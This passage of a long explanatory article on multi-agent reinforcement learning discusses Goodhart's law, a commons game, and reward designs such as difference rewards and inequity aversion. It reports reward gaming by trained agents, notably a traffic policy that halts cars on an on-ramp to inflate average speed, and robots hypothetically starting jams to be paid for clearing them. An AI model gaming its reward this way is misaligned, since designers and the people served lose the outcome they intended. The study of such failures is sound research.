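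Brambati and colleagues also tried a cost based on the size of each agent's Voronoi cell, the measure of danger in selfish herds. This cost strongly rewarded moving from the edge of the group to the inside, but the agents learned similar policies and formed similar flocks.

### Vision without a cost for blocked views

What agents can see may also affect how a group behaves when the reward has no term for views or spacing. In *Emergent aggregation from collective foraging*, Muñoz-Gil, Lopez-Incera and colleagues (2026) trained agents whose only reward was 1 point for each target they found. The agents could not see the targets, but they could see other agents inside a narrow cone and whether any of those agents had recently found a target. Each agent learned its own policy.

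With a short visual range, the agents searched as if they were alone. With a longer one, they turned at random until they saw a successful agent, then headed straight for it. In one set-up, the behaviour changed at a range of 6 steps, in an area 50 steps across. The agents with the longer range gathered in clusters and found targets at a higher rate, so the group benefited from an unintended pattern. Just below the range where clusters appeared, the agents were further apart than they would be by chance, because they usually turned when they saw an agent that had not found anything.

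In these runs, a target that one agent had taken was still available to the others. When Muñoz-Gil and colleagues made each taken target temporarily unavailable to everyone, clusters formed only at a longer visual range. Following a successful agent brings less reward if the target is likely to be unavailable when the follower arrives. A designer who gives robots better cameras could therefore cause them to cluster instead of searching alone, without changing their reward.

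Foragers can also learn to spread out. In an example from *Emergent Collaborative and Competitive Behavior*, part of the documentation for the Abmarl simulation library, agents collect resources that they can see up to three squares away. Each agent is rewarded for what it collects and penalized slightly for taking time and for trying to leave the map. The agents learned to stay out of one another's sight and cover more of the map, although no term in the reward depended on the distance between them.

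The documentation attributes this to cooperation, since every forager loses less to the time penalty if the group finishes quickly. Self-interest could produce the same pattern, because a forager that searches next to another finds fewer resources left for itself. The evidence consists of descriptions of video clips, without measurements that could distinguish the two explanations. In either case, a nearby forager is a sign that the area is already being searched, whereas for the agents that Muñoz-Gil and colleagues trained, a successful neighbour was the only clue to where the targets were.

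## Whether these failures are cases of Goodhart's law

When ten rows of spectators all stand up, or robots each wait for another to clear a doorway, each agent pursues its reward and the group does worse than it could. Many people would call this Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

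Calling a failure a case of Goodhart's law matters because it suggests that the designer should look for a better measure. But if the failure comes from a conflict between the agents' interests, the designer can measure everything perfectly and still get a bad result.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and distinguishes four variants. The examples in the table are invented.

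| Variant | What breaks the link | Example with several robots |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy contains noise, so choosing the highest score also selects for luck | A designer trains 50 teams and keeps the one that gets the most robots through a door in one short test. That team was probably lucky as well as good. |
| Extremal | Optimisation leads to conditions in which the old relationship no longer holds | Faster robots empty a room sooner, until they are so fast that they all reach the door at once and jam. |
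| Causal | The designer's intervention changes how the proxy and the goal are related | Robots keep wide gaps when traffic flows well, so the designer rewards wide gaps. The robots hang back and fewer get through. |
| Adversarial | An agent with different goals exploits the proxy | The designer pays robots for each jam they clear, and they start jams in order to clear them. |

The last example follows the same pattern as the story behind the cobra effect. British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

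Regressional failure only reduces the benefit of optimising. If skill and luck contribute equally to the spread of test scores, a team that scores 10 points above average is typically about 5 points better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this loss unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The paper describes extremal failure as harder to anticipate, because the system's behaviour changes sharply once optimisation goes far enough.

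An imperfect proxy does not always fail when an agent optimises it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tested this with single agents in a wide range of small simulated environments. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell as the agent optimised the proxy harder.

### When more optimisation stops helping and when it harms

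El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write a proxy as the goal plus an error:

M = G + ξ

Here M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the error. They model optimisation as keeping only the options with the highest M, such as the top 1% of all possible policies, and work out what G those options have. In most of their results, the error is independent of the goal. How much optimisation helps then depends on how common very large errors are:

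- If the goal and the error both follow a normal distribution, huge errors are extremely rare. The correlation between M and G among the best-scoring options does shrink to zero, but very slowly.
- If errors follow an exponential distribution and the goal has a maximum, selecting harder stops making any difference to G after a certain point. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law.
- If errors follow a power law, huge errors are much more common. When they are common enough relative to high values of the goal, a higher M goes with a lower G among the top options, and further selection does harm. This is a strong Goodhart's law.

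For example, suppose G lies between 0 and 1 and errors follow a power law. An option with M = 2 probably has a fairly high G, because a higher G means a smaller error is needed to reach 2. An option with M = 1,000 must have an error of at least 999 whatever its G is, so its G is likely to be about average. Moderate selection for M therefore raises G, but extreme selection loses that gain.

Even a close correlation may not be enough in such cases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with a correlation of 0.9 between M and G, keeping less than about the top half of the options can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

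Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. They also look separately at whether M remains informative and at what happens to G, which gives four possible outcomes as optimisation continues:

- **No Goodhart:** M stays correlated with G, and G approaches its maximum.
- **Benign:** The correlation disappears, but G still approaches its maximum.
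- **Weak:** G stays below some level short of its maximum.
- **Strong:** G falls to its minimum. This is a stricter definition than the one from 2024, which required only a negative correlation.

If the goal G and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the outcome is benign, even when they are correlated. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of a strong Goodhart's law, the goal is always positive and the error tends to be large when the goal is small. Selecting for a high measure M then mostly selects for a large error, which drives G towards zero. G falls faster in this example when huge errors are rarer, the opposite of what the earlier results would suggest. The damage therefore depends on how the error is related to the goal as well as how large the error can get.

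### Failures that need several parties

These models have one optimiser and one proxy. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, extends the earlier classification to systems with several agents and describes five types of failure:

- **Accidental steering:** Agents together push a system somewhere that at least one of them did not anticipate. Two pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars.
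- **Coordination failure:** Agents clash although their goals are compatible. Scientists may all benefit from one another's research but still use up effort competing for the same grants.
- **Adversarial optimisation:** One agent exploits gaps in another's model of the world. A trader can make trades that trick others into buying, then profit from the change in price.
- **Input spoofing and filtering:** One agent gives another false evidence or hides true evidence. Some traders place orders that they intend to cancel, to make demand look higher than it is.
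- **Goal co-option:** One agent controls a system that another relies on. An attacker could rewrite the other agent's reward function or change the labels in its training data.

Only the first two can happen without anyone meaning harm, so they are the closest to the effects of reward shaping. In one of Manheim's models of accidental steering, each agent's metric is its own variable. The goal rises with the total of these variables up to a threshold and collapses beyond it. Suppose the goal equals 50 plus the total when the total is at most 100, and 50 minus the total when it is higher. If ten agents are at 10 each, the goal is 150. If each of them goes up to 11, every metric improves by 1 but the goal drops to −60. Manheim compares this to fishing in several regions, where each group sees only its local fish and the whole population collapses once the combined catch is too large.

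This is a Goodhart failure in the ordinary sense, because all the proxies rise while the goal falls. Manheim traces all five types to agents' incomplete models of one another. In the fishing example, the groups might stop in time if they could see the total catch.

### The argument and its premises

The argument that group failures are Goodhart failures has four premises:

1. The designer's goal is a good group result, W.
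2. The designer gives each agent a reward that serves as a proxy for W.
3. Training optimises these rewards.
4. Optimising them breaks their link to W.

A Goodhart failure occurs when optimising a proxy breaks its link to the goal, so the conclusion follows if the premises are true. The policy paper *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) similarly names Goodhart's law as the risk of training multiple agents, because attempts to control a metric can backfire once other agents learn to respond to them.

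The first premise is true by definition. The second fits a robot's reward for reaching its target, since a group usually does better when more of its robots arrive. It fits a survival bonus less well if the designer never thought about the group. The third assumes that training succeeds, but it often fails. The fourth is the most disputed, and a small game with no measurement error shows why.

### A commons with nothing mismeasured

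Suppose that N agents share a resource. Agent i uses xᵢ units and earns

rᵢ = xᵢ(a − X)

where X is the total use by all agents and a is a constant. The more the group uses, the less each unit earns. The designer wants the highest total earnings, so W = X(a − X), which is exactly the sum of the agents' rewards.

W is highest when X = a/2, which gives a²/4. To find the equilibrium, consider an agent that increases its use slightly while the others stay the same. Per unit of increase, it earns a − X on the extra use and loses xᵢ because its existing units now earn less. It has no reason to change when the two are equal, so xᵢ = a − X. If all N agents are in this position, each uses a/(N+1), and

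W = a²N/(N+1)²

Dividing by a²/4 gives 4N/(N+1)², the share of the best possible result that the group achieves. A single agent achieves 100%, two achieve 89%, five 56%, ten 33% and a hundred 4%.

The table shows the game for ten agents with a = 110, all using the same amount. The last two columns give the effect per unit of extra use when one agent slightly increases its use.

| Use per agent | W | Effect on the agent's own reward | Effect on W |
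|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | +99 | +90 |
| 3 | 2,400 | +77 | +50 |
| 5.5 | 3,025 | +49.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 2,400 | +22 | −50 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0 | −90 |

If the agents start at 1 unit each and gradually increase their use, W rises to its maximum at 5.5 units each and then falls back to its starting value. This looks like the rise and fall that Karwowski and colleagues observed. They developed a method that stops training before the fall. Stopping these agents at 5.5 would also prevent the fall, as long as none of them learned any further.

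One objection to calling this a Goodhart failure is that the rewards add up to W at every point, so nothing was mismeasured. A single agent with the same reward formula reaches the optimum, and the result gets worse only as the number of agents grows. In a typical Goodhart failure, the proxy also looks good while performance on the goal gets worse. Here each agent earns 302.5 at the optimum and only 100 at the equilibrium, so a designer who looked only at the rewards would notice that something was wrong.

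The usual reply is that the proxy is a single agent's reward, which is a poor measure of that agent's effect on W. When each agent uses 5.5 units, using more raises an agent's reward by 49.5 per unit but does not raise W, because the other nine together lose the same amount. If one agent maximizes its own reward while the others stay at 5.5, it increases its use to 30.25. Its reward, the proxy, rises from 302.5 to 915, while W, the goal, falls from 3,025 to 2,412.

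The equation M = G + ξ leads to the same conclusion. An agent's reward is W minus what the others earn, so the error ξ is minus the others' earnings. When the agent takes more, the others earn less and the error rises. The error is therefore closely related to the goal, as it is in Majka and El-Mhamdi's harmful example. However, their theory covers only one optimiser, so it does not predict what happens when ten agents take from one another.

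The reply correctly identifies the fault and suggests a repair. If each agent's reward were also reduced by the losses it caused the others, the third column of the table would match the fourth, and ten agents using 5.5 units each would have no reason to take more.

But the gap between an agent's reward and its effect on W exists even at 1 unit each, where it is 99 against 90, so the reply does not show that optimisation broke a working proxy. As use increases, the gap becomes large enough to matter. The commons is therefore a Goodhart failure only if any reward that misstates an agent's effect on the group counts as a failed proxy. "Conflicting incentives" is a more informative name, because measuring earnings more accurately would not change the result.

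Manheim blames multi-agent failures on incomplete models of other agents, but these do not explain this failure either. At the equilibrium, each agent would still choose 10 units even if it knew exactly what the other nine were using. In the fishing example, by contrast, seeing the total catch could help. The 10-unit outcome fits Altmann and colleagues' definition of emergence if each agent's specification is to maximise its own earnings given what the others do.

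Changing what agents aim for may only partly prevent these failures. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) simulated agents that competed for a fixed amount of computing power. Changing their instructions reduced the harm to the group but did not eliminate it, and the paper suggests that such systems may need coordination mechanisms or hard limits.

### Cars that hold back merging traffic

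*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a well-known traffic experiment that simulated a highway with cars joining from an on-ramp. A learned policy controlled some of the cars, and a standard model of human driving controlled the rest. The goal was short commutes, but the reward was based on the cars' average speed. The resulting failure came from this mismatch, though it looks like another conflict between individuals and the group.

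Policies with small neural networks let the controlled cars merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Policies with larger networks stopped these cars on the ramp. The many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose, but the average commute became much longer because the cars on the ramp were stuck. Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behaviour a phase transition, which is hard to predict from smaller networks because they show no sign of it.

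Average speed and average travel time can both rise at once. Suppose that 20 cars each have to travel 1 kilometre. If they all merge and drive at 20 metres per second, each trip takes 50 seconds. If two cars stop on the ramp for the whole 300-second run, the other 18 can drive at 25 metres per second and arrive in 40 seconds. The average speed rises from 20 to 22.5 metres per second, but the average time rises from 50 to 66 seconds, even if the two stopped cars count as arriving when the run ends.

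In this experiment, a single policy sets the acceleration of every controlled car and receives one reward for the traffic as a whole. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses the same task and describes each action as a list of ten numbers for a fleet of cars. The failure therefore comes from a wrong measure, not from conflicting incentives. If each car were rewarded for its own speed, a car that stopped on the ramp would earn nothing and would have an incentive to merge. A shared reward, a common remedy for conflicting incentives, would not help because the cars already have one.

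Pan and colleagues classify this as an error of concept, since speed and commute time are different ways to define congestion. Their other two types of error are giving the right terms the wrong weights and measuring the right thing over too small an area, as when a city monitors speeds only on its highways and may push congestion onto local streets. Each agent's reward in the commons could fit this last type because it measures the right thing for only one agent, although the ten rewards together leave nothing out, while the city leaves its local streets unmonitored.

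Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) later showed in *Correlated Proxies* why speed looked like a reasonable proxy. Higher speeds do go with shorter commutes when the controlled cars drive like humans. The correlation fails in a case of extremal Goodhart when a policy optimises speed, because the policy creates situations that human drivers almost never create, such as a car stopped indefinitely on a ramp.

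Pan and colleagues reported a negative correlation for this proxy, measured over whole runs of their own learned policies, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues measured the correlation moment by moment under human-like driving. A proxy's correlation with the goal depends on the behaviour that produced the data, so a designer who checks a proxy against ordinary traffic learns little about how well it will track the goal in training.

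Laidlaw and colleagues then trained policies on the speed reward with a penalty for reaching situations that are rare in human-like driving. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs.

| Policy | True reward, in thousands |
|---|---|
| Human-like driving | −2.28 |
| Trained on the speed reward | −57.38 |
| Trained on the speed reward, with the penalty | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

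With the penalty, the result went from 25 times worse than human-like driving to about twice as good. The penalty works only if the designer has a reasonable policy for the agents to stay close to, and it would not by itself remove a conflict between them.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead corrected the reward. They repeatedly compared runs of the trained policy with runs of a reference policy that imitated human driving, recorded which run was better, and learned a correction to add to the speed reward. Training on the corrected reward produced better driving than the reference policy's. The method had a statistically significant advantage over every alternative in the other three tasks, but not in the traffic task. They also used the true reward to decide which run was better, rather than asking people, who might judge whole traffic runs less reliably.

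*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a version of the traffic task in which the proxy and the true reward share a term for acceleration, with a weight of 1, and a term for headway, the gap to the car in front, with a weight of 0.1. They differ only in the remaining term, which is speed in the proxy and commute time in the true reward. The paper looks for the worst true reward still correlated with the proxy. In the traffic task, this worst case put the most weight on headway, so correcting the speed term might not remove every weakness.

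### Five kinds of failure

The highway and the commons are two of at least five kinds of unexpected group result, and only the first is clearly a Goodhart failure:

- **Wrong measure:** The reward leaves out or distorts something in W, as on the highway.
- **Conflicting incentives:** Each agent gains by doing something that costs the others more, as in the commons.
- **A bad choice among equilibria:** The agents settle on one stable outcome when a better one exists. In the five-cell stag hunt, this can happen even if each hunter receives the sum of both rewards, which is exactly W, because neither gains by switching alone once both hunt hares. The reward has no error for optimisation to exploit, so this is not a Goodhart failure.
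- **Failed learning:** The agents have not learned to maximise their rewards. Two robots that keep giving way to each other at a door are an example if either would earn more by going first. Goodhart's law describes the effects of too much optimisation, and here there is too little.
- **A harmless surprise:** The designer did not expect the pattern, but W is no worse for it. The foragers that clustered around successful neighbours found more targets than they would have by searching alone.

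Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, similarly distinguish an objective that misstates the developer's intention from training that fails to achieve the objective. They divide the second problem into three parts: the network may be unable to represent the best policy, the training data may differ from the conditions of use, or training may stop before it finds the best policy available. In a group, the other agents add to the mismatch between training and use, because an agent may later meet partners that behave differently from those it trained with.

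### Tests that tell them apart

There seems to be no standard procedure for diagnosing a group failure, but the definitions suggest four tests. The table shows the result each test would typically give for the four kinds of real failure.

| | Train one agent alone | Let one controller maximise the summed reward | Check whether any agent gains by deviating | Repeat with new random seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
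| Wrong measure | May fail | W stays low | Tells little | Usually the same result |
| Conflicting incentives | Succeeds | W rises | No agent gains at the learned outcome, but some would at the controller's | Usually the same result |
| Bad equilibrium | Succeeds | W rises | No agent gains at either outcome | Result may change |
| Failed learning | May fail | W rises if the controller learns well | Some agent gains at the learned outcome | Result often changes |

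Before running any of these, a designer should measure W directly and compare it with W in runs without the pattern, because an unexpected pattern that does no harm doesn't need to be fixed. Whether the pattern is harmful depends on what W includes. If the agents in the commons were competing companies and a − X were the price of their product, the "overuse" would mean more goods at lower prices. The companies would earn less, but a designer who also cared about customers might prefer this outcome.

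Training one agent alone can reveal faults that have nothing to do with the group. The pedestrians that stood still to save energy might well have done so in an empty street. But passing this test does not prove that the measure is right. A controlled car alone on the ramp would merge even under the speed reward, because there would be no traffic for it to slow down.

Letting one controller choose every agent's actions removes conflicts of interest. In the commons, a controller that maximised the sum of the rewards would choose the optimal total of 55 units. On the highway, a single controller was already maximising the group's reward and still blocked the ramp, which shows that the failure came from the measure.

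This test becomes difficult as the group grows. Ten robots with five possible moves each have almost 10 million joint moves at every step, so a controller may do badly just because it has too much to learn. A designer can sometimes run a planning algorithm on a small version of the problem instead.

To check for deviations, the designer freezes all the policies but one, retrains that agent and sees whether it earns more. If it does, the group was not at an equilibrium and learning was incomplete. If no agent earns more, the designer can repeat the test from the controller's better outcome. In the commons, an agent would then increase its use from 5.5 to 30.25 units, which reveals a conflict of incentives. In the stag hunt, neither hunter would leave the stag, so the incentives allow the better outcome but the agents failed to reach it.

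Hahn and colleagues ran a test of this kind with mixed groups of fish. They found that the full flock was an equilibrium but a bad one, since all the fish survived longer in another. A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because the retrained agent may have failed to find a better policy.

**Repeating the training with new random seeds** changes the starting networks and the agents' random choices during exploration. If the same rewards sometimes lead to a good group outcome and sometimes to a bad one, the incentives alone cannot explain the bad one. But a bad outcome in every run does not show that the incentives alone explain it. In a stag hunt, for example, hunters that start by choosing at random may settle on hares every time, although hunting the stag together is also an equilibrium.

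A designer who trains the group only a few times can also miss a rare problem. If a jam develops in 20% of training runs, the chance of seeing no jam in five runs is 33%. The designer would need 14 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

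## Reward designs that tie individual incentives to the group's result

When conflicting incentives cause a bad group outcome, the designer has to change the rewards so that an agent gains by helping the group. The simplest way is to give every agent the group objective W as its own reward.

### Shared reward and lazy agents

Under a shared reward, agents gain and lose together, so none can gain by harming the group. In the ten-agent commons, for example, every agent would do best if the group's total use were the optimal 55 units. But this is difficult to learn, because an agent finds out which actions are good by comparing the rewards that follow them, and a shared reward also depends on what the other agents did.

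Suppose 101 agents act at random and each action moves W up or down by 1. Any one agent's effect is hard to detect because the other 100 together typically move W by about 10 on each step. An agent would have to average over about 100 steps to reduce this noise to the size of its own effect. With 10,000 other agents, it would need about 10,000 steps.

Heuthe, Panizon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Counterfactual rewards promote collective transport using individually controlled swarm microrobots* that an agent with limited vision may be unable to tell a reward it earned from one earned by agents it cannot see.

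When agents share the group's reward, some learn to do nothing, which researchers call the lazy agent problem. Suppose one robot has learned to deliver 10 boxes an hour, while a second is still untrained. When the second robot drives around, it gets in the way and the pair delivers only 8. Both receive the pair's total as their reward, so the second robot gets 10 for standing still and 8 for moving. It learns to stand still, although with practice it might have doubled the total. This is a failure of learning, because the second robot would get a higher reward if it learned to help. In the volunteer's dilemma, by contrast, each robot gains by leaving the work to another.

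Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) reject shared rewards for this reason in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, and note that the problem grows with the number of agents. They add that agents trained on a group reward adapt to their particular teammates, and that in practice an agent may not have access to the group's total, for example because of privacy. They did not test a shared reward in their experiments.

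### Difference rewards

A difference reward pays each agent for its own contribution to the group:

Dᵢ = W − W₋ᵢ

Here W₋ᵢ is the value W would have had if agent i had been absent or had taken some default action. If 12 robots a minute get through a door and 10 would have got through without robot i, robot i's difference reward is 2. If 15 would have got through without it, its reward is −3.

Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, call a reward of this type "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. They set out two requirements for an agent's reward:

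- It should be factored. If an agent changes its action while the others keep theirs, its reward should rise only when W rises.
- It should be learnable. The agent's own actions should have a large effect on its reward compared with the effect of everyone else's actions.

The two requirements can conflict. Suppose two agents choose the numbers x and y, and W is x times y. If the first agent's reward is x, the other agent can't affect it, so it is perfectly learnable. But when y is negative, raising x lowers W, so the reward is not factored. A shared reward is always factored, but it is hard to learn from in a large group.

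A difference reward is factored because W₋ᵢ does not depend on agent i's action, so changing that action changes Dᵢ and W by the same amount. A difference reward is also usually easier to learn from than a shared reward, because subtracting W₋ᵢ removes much of the variation that the other agents cause.

As in the commons game, agents can produce a low W even when their rewards add up to W. Wolpert and Tumer's example is rush-hour traffic, where drivers choosing independently can jam the road even if W is the sum of their individual results.

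### Restoring the optimum in the commons

In the commons, agent i uses xᵢ units and earns xᵢ(a − X), where X is the total use, and W is X(a − X). Without agent i, the total use would be X − xᵢ, so its difference reward is

Dᵢ = X(a − X) − (X − xᵢ)(a − X + xᵢ) = xᵢ(a − X) − xᵢ(X − xᵢ)

The first part of the result is what the agent earns. The second is what the others lose, since each unit the agent uses lowers the earnings on each of their X − xᵢ units by 1. The difference reward therefore subtracts the whole externality from the agent's earnings.

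A small increase in the agent's use changes both Dᵢ and W by a − 2X per unit. At equilibrium this rate must be zero, so X = a/2, which gives the group its highest total. With ten agents and a = 110, an agent that raised its use from 5.5 units to 30.25 would receive 915 under the earlier reward but −582 under the difference reward.

The difference reward determines the total the agents use but not how they divide it. Each agent's incentive to change depends only on X, so any division of the 55 units is an equilibrium. If one agent used all 55 and the other nine used none, W would still be at its maximum, but the equality score would be only 0.1. A designer who wants equal shares has to include equality in W.

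### The bar experiment

Wolpert and Tumer compared three rewards in a version of the El Farol bar problem. Every week, each of 168 agents chose one of seven nights to go to the bar. A night with x guests was worth αx·e^(−x/6) to the group, where α was the weight of that night. This value peaks at six guests, because the bar is too quiet with fewer and too crowded with more.

The first reward split each night's value equally among the agents who attended that night. The second gave every agent the total for the whole week. The third, a difference reward, compared the night's value with and without the agent.

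Suppose all nights have a weight of 1 and a seventh guest joins a night with six. The night's value falls from 2.21 to 2.18. Under the equal split, the new guest receives 0.31, which is more than a very crowded night would give. Under the difference reward, the guest receives −0.03 and would do better to stay on the crowded night.

The best arrangement puts six guests on each of six nights and the other 132 on the remaining night, for a total of about 13.2. Under the equal split, agents would keep leaving the crowded night until every night had 24 guests, which would lower the total to about 3.1.

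The researchers tested two versions of the experiment, one with all nights weighted equally and one with only one night counting. They averaged the results over 50 runs.

| Reward | Only one night counts | All nights count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split of the night's value | Poor, and worse as learning went on | Poor, and worse as learning went on |
| Shared reward | Best result after 1,250 weeks | Best result after 6,500 weeks |
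| Difference reward | Best result after about 250 weeks | Best result after fewer than about 220 weeks |

The shared reward and the difference reward led to the same result, but learning from the shared reward took 5 times as long in one case and more than 30 times as long in the other. In the version where one night counted, the shared reward also worked worse as the number of agents grew. Agents needed less information with the difference reward, because each had to know only how many guests came on its own night.

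### Imagining an agent's absence

To calculate a difference reward, the designer has to decide what an agent's absence would have changed. In the bar experiment, Wolpert and Tumer removed one agent from the count and left the others where they were. This worked because the agents affected one another only through their rewards.

They then built a case where it fails. Some agents were leaders, and each had two followers who always went on the same night as the leader. For example, suppose the group scores 1 if all three go on night 1 and 0 if all three go on night 0. The formula for W also gives a score of 2 when the leader goes on night 0 and the followers go on night 1, although this can never happen. If the default action is to go on night 0 and the designer resets only the leader, a leader who picks night 1 receives 1 − 2 = −1. A leader who picks night 0 receives 0, so it learns to pick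 the worse night. If the designer also resets the followers, picking night 1 gives 1 − 0 = 1, and the leader learns to pick the better night.

In their experiment, groups whose followers had been guessed wrongly did worse as they learned. After 500 weeks, the researchers switched on a program that looked for the two agents whose attendance correlated most closely with each agent's own. Once the difference reward reset these agents too, the groups quickly reached the best result. The fix relied on a strong correlation, which existed because followers always copied their leader. Weak or delayed effects would make it harder to find out which robots a given robot affects.

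Robots that search for objects and carry them home raise the same question. *Heterogeneous foraging swarms can be better* (2024) shows that different assumptions about what the swarm would have done without a robot give upper and lower bounds on that robot's reward. Experiments with real and simulated robots suggest that the approach can still work when the exact reward is unknown.

### Microrobots that push a rod together

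Heuthe and colleagues used a difference reward to train physical robots to rotate a rod 100 micrometres long, which no single robot could move effectively. Each robot was a glass sphere 6 micrometres across with a carbon cap. A laser heated the cap, which made the sphere move through the surrounding liquid. Every 10 seconds, each robot could go forward, turn left, turn right or stay still. It sensed only where the rod was and how crowded the area in front of it was.

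The researchers measured the group's performance by how fast the rod turned. After each step, a computer simulated the same step once for every robot, leaving that robot out. Each robot's reward was proportional to the difference between the real rotation and the simulated one. The researchers left random motion out of the simulation because it would have added noise to the reward, and they rescaled the results to correct for systematic errors.

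At first the robots moved randomly and sometimes turned the rod by bumping into it. After about ten practice runs, they had learned to approach the rod, but they pushed without coordination and it barely turned. From about the twentieth run, they gathered at the two ends and pushed in opposite directions. The rod's speed rose quickly until about the fortieth run and then levelled off.

In simulations, robots trained with the difference reward learned faster and performed better than robots trained with a shared reward. They also outperformed robots trained with a hand-made reward for the turning force each one applied, a reward that led to a biased strategy. The second comparison is limited because the researchers tried only one hand-made reward.

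To train the robots for a new task, the researchers only had to change how they measured group performance. They replaced rotation with the reduction in the rod's distance from a target and added a bonus for the whole group when the rod arrived. This time they trained only in simulation, and the real robots then delivered the rod in more than 90% of runs.

Training with a difference reward does not ensure that agents will perform well in a group of a different size. Robots trained in groups of about 35 turned a rod equally well in a group of 20. In groups more than twice the original size, they did worse because they packed together around the rod and blocked its rotation. In simulations where robots were trained in larger groups, performance kept improving with group size.

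A difference reward also does not remove bad equilibria. In the five-cell stag hunt, when both hunters are on the hares, neither has a reason to switch on its own, just as under a shared reward.

### Inequity aversion in Harvest and Cleanup

Instead of calculating each agent's contribution, a designer can penalise agents for earning more or less than others. Hughes and colleagues took a formula for this from economics, where Fehr and Schmidt had proposed it in 1999 to explain why people give up money to avoid unequal results:

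Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N−1) · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N−1) · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

The sums run over all other agents j. The α term penalises an agent for being behind others, and the β term penalises it for being ahead. The researchers compare these penalties to envy and guilt. Suppose five agents have α = 5 and β = 0.05, the values that worked best. If one agent earns 10 and the other four earn 2 each, the leader's penalty is 0.05 × 8 = 0.4. Each of the others is behind one agent by 8, so its penalty is 5/4 × 8 = 10.

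Agents in a simulation rarely earn rewards at the same moment, so the researchers compared running totals in which older rewards count for less over time. Each agent could see all the agents' totals.

They tested groups of five agents in two games. Harvest is a version of Perolat and colleagues' orchard, where picking too fast stops the apples from growing back. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if a river is clean enough. Waste keeps flowing into the river, and agents have to leave the field to remove it. Cleaning earns no reward, so each agent does better by picking apples while another cleans. At the start of a run, the river is so dirty that no apples grow.

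In both games, agents could fine one another. A fine removed 50 points from its target and 1 point from the agent that imposed it, while an apple was worth 1 point.

| Term added to each agent's reward | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for being ahead | Two of the five agents kept cleaning, and the group collected many more apples | Small improvement |
| Penalty for being behind | No improvement | Larger improvement in the harvest, even when only one agent had the penalty |

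In Cleanup, an agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning, because cleaning produces apples for the others. In Harvest, being ahead is a less reliable sign that an agent is picking too much, since its rewards also depend on where the apples happen to be. Agents that are behind help by fining those that pick the most, which gives the fined agents an immediate reason to hold back.

When the researchers delayed the penalties, the benefits disappeared. They conclude that the penalties help because they lower an agent's reward immediately after a harmful choice, long before the apples run out.

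These terms do not reliably raise W. Each successful fine lowers the group's total by 51 points, and in Harvest the fines offset much of what the agents gained from better picking. In another test, two agents collected apples in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The agent with fewer apples could press a button that destroyed all the uncollected apples in the other room. Agents with a penalty for being behind pressed it, even though this gained them no apples.

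The penalty for being ahead worked in Cleanup only when most of the group had it, because agents without it could exploit those that cleaned.

Agents can also earn equal rewards while overusing the resource. In the ten-agent commons, everyone earns the same when each agent uses 10 units, so nobody is penalized. An agent that used less would be penalized for falling behind, and one that used more would be penalized for moving ahead, so both penalties help keep the group at this bad equilibrium. The penalty for being ahead could also make 5.5 units each stable, but only if β were at least 0.9.

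### Learning a reward from group results

Caftory and colleagues let a neural network work out which individual actions lead to good group results. Their method, called Multi-Agent Reward Prediction, repeats three steps:

1. The agents play complete runs of Harvest, and a program scores each run on a group measure such as efficiency or equality.
2. A network learns to give each agent a reward for every action, so that the rewards in the better of two runs add up to more.
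3. Each agent trains on its own predicted rewards and never sees the group score.

If the rewards in two runs add up to s₁ and s₂, the network's estimate that the first run is better is

P = e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂))

With totals of 3 and 1, this gives 88%. Training adjusts the network until its estimates match the scores.

The researchers compared two versions of the method. One added up the rewards of all the agents in a run. The other used one agent's record at a time and gave every agent in the better run the better label, including any that had behaved badly.

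For comparison, they trained agents with a standard policy-gradient method on the usual reward of 1 per apple. These agents stripped the orchard and never recovered, whatever settings the researchers tried. Agents trained with a version of Q-learning eventually recovered, as the agents in the original orchard experiment had.

Both versions of the reward prediction method led the agents to harvest sustainably. In the version that added up all the rewards, the network learned to assign a lower reward to an apple with no others nearby than to one with four neighbours. It thus learned the main externality in the game without any information about how apples grow. The version that treated agents separately showed no clear difference between the two kinds of apple.

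When the second version aimed only for efficiency, equality steadily fell. Both versions kept equality high when the group measure was efficiency multiplied by equality. For every pair of measures the researchers tried, adding a second measure improved that measure without reducing efficiency.

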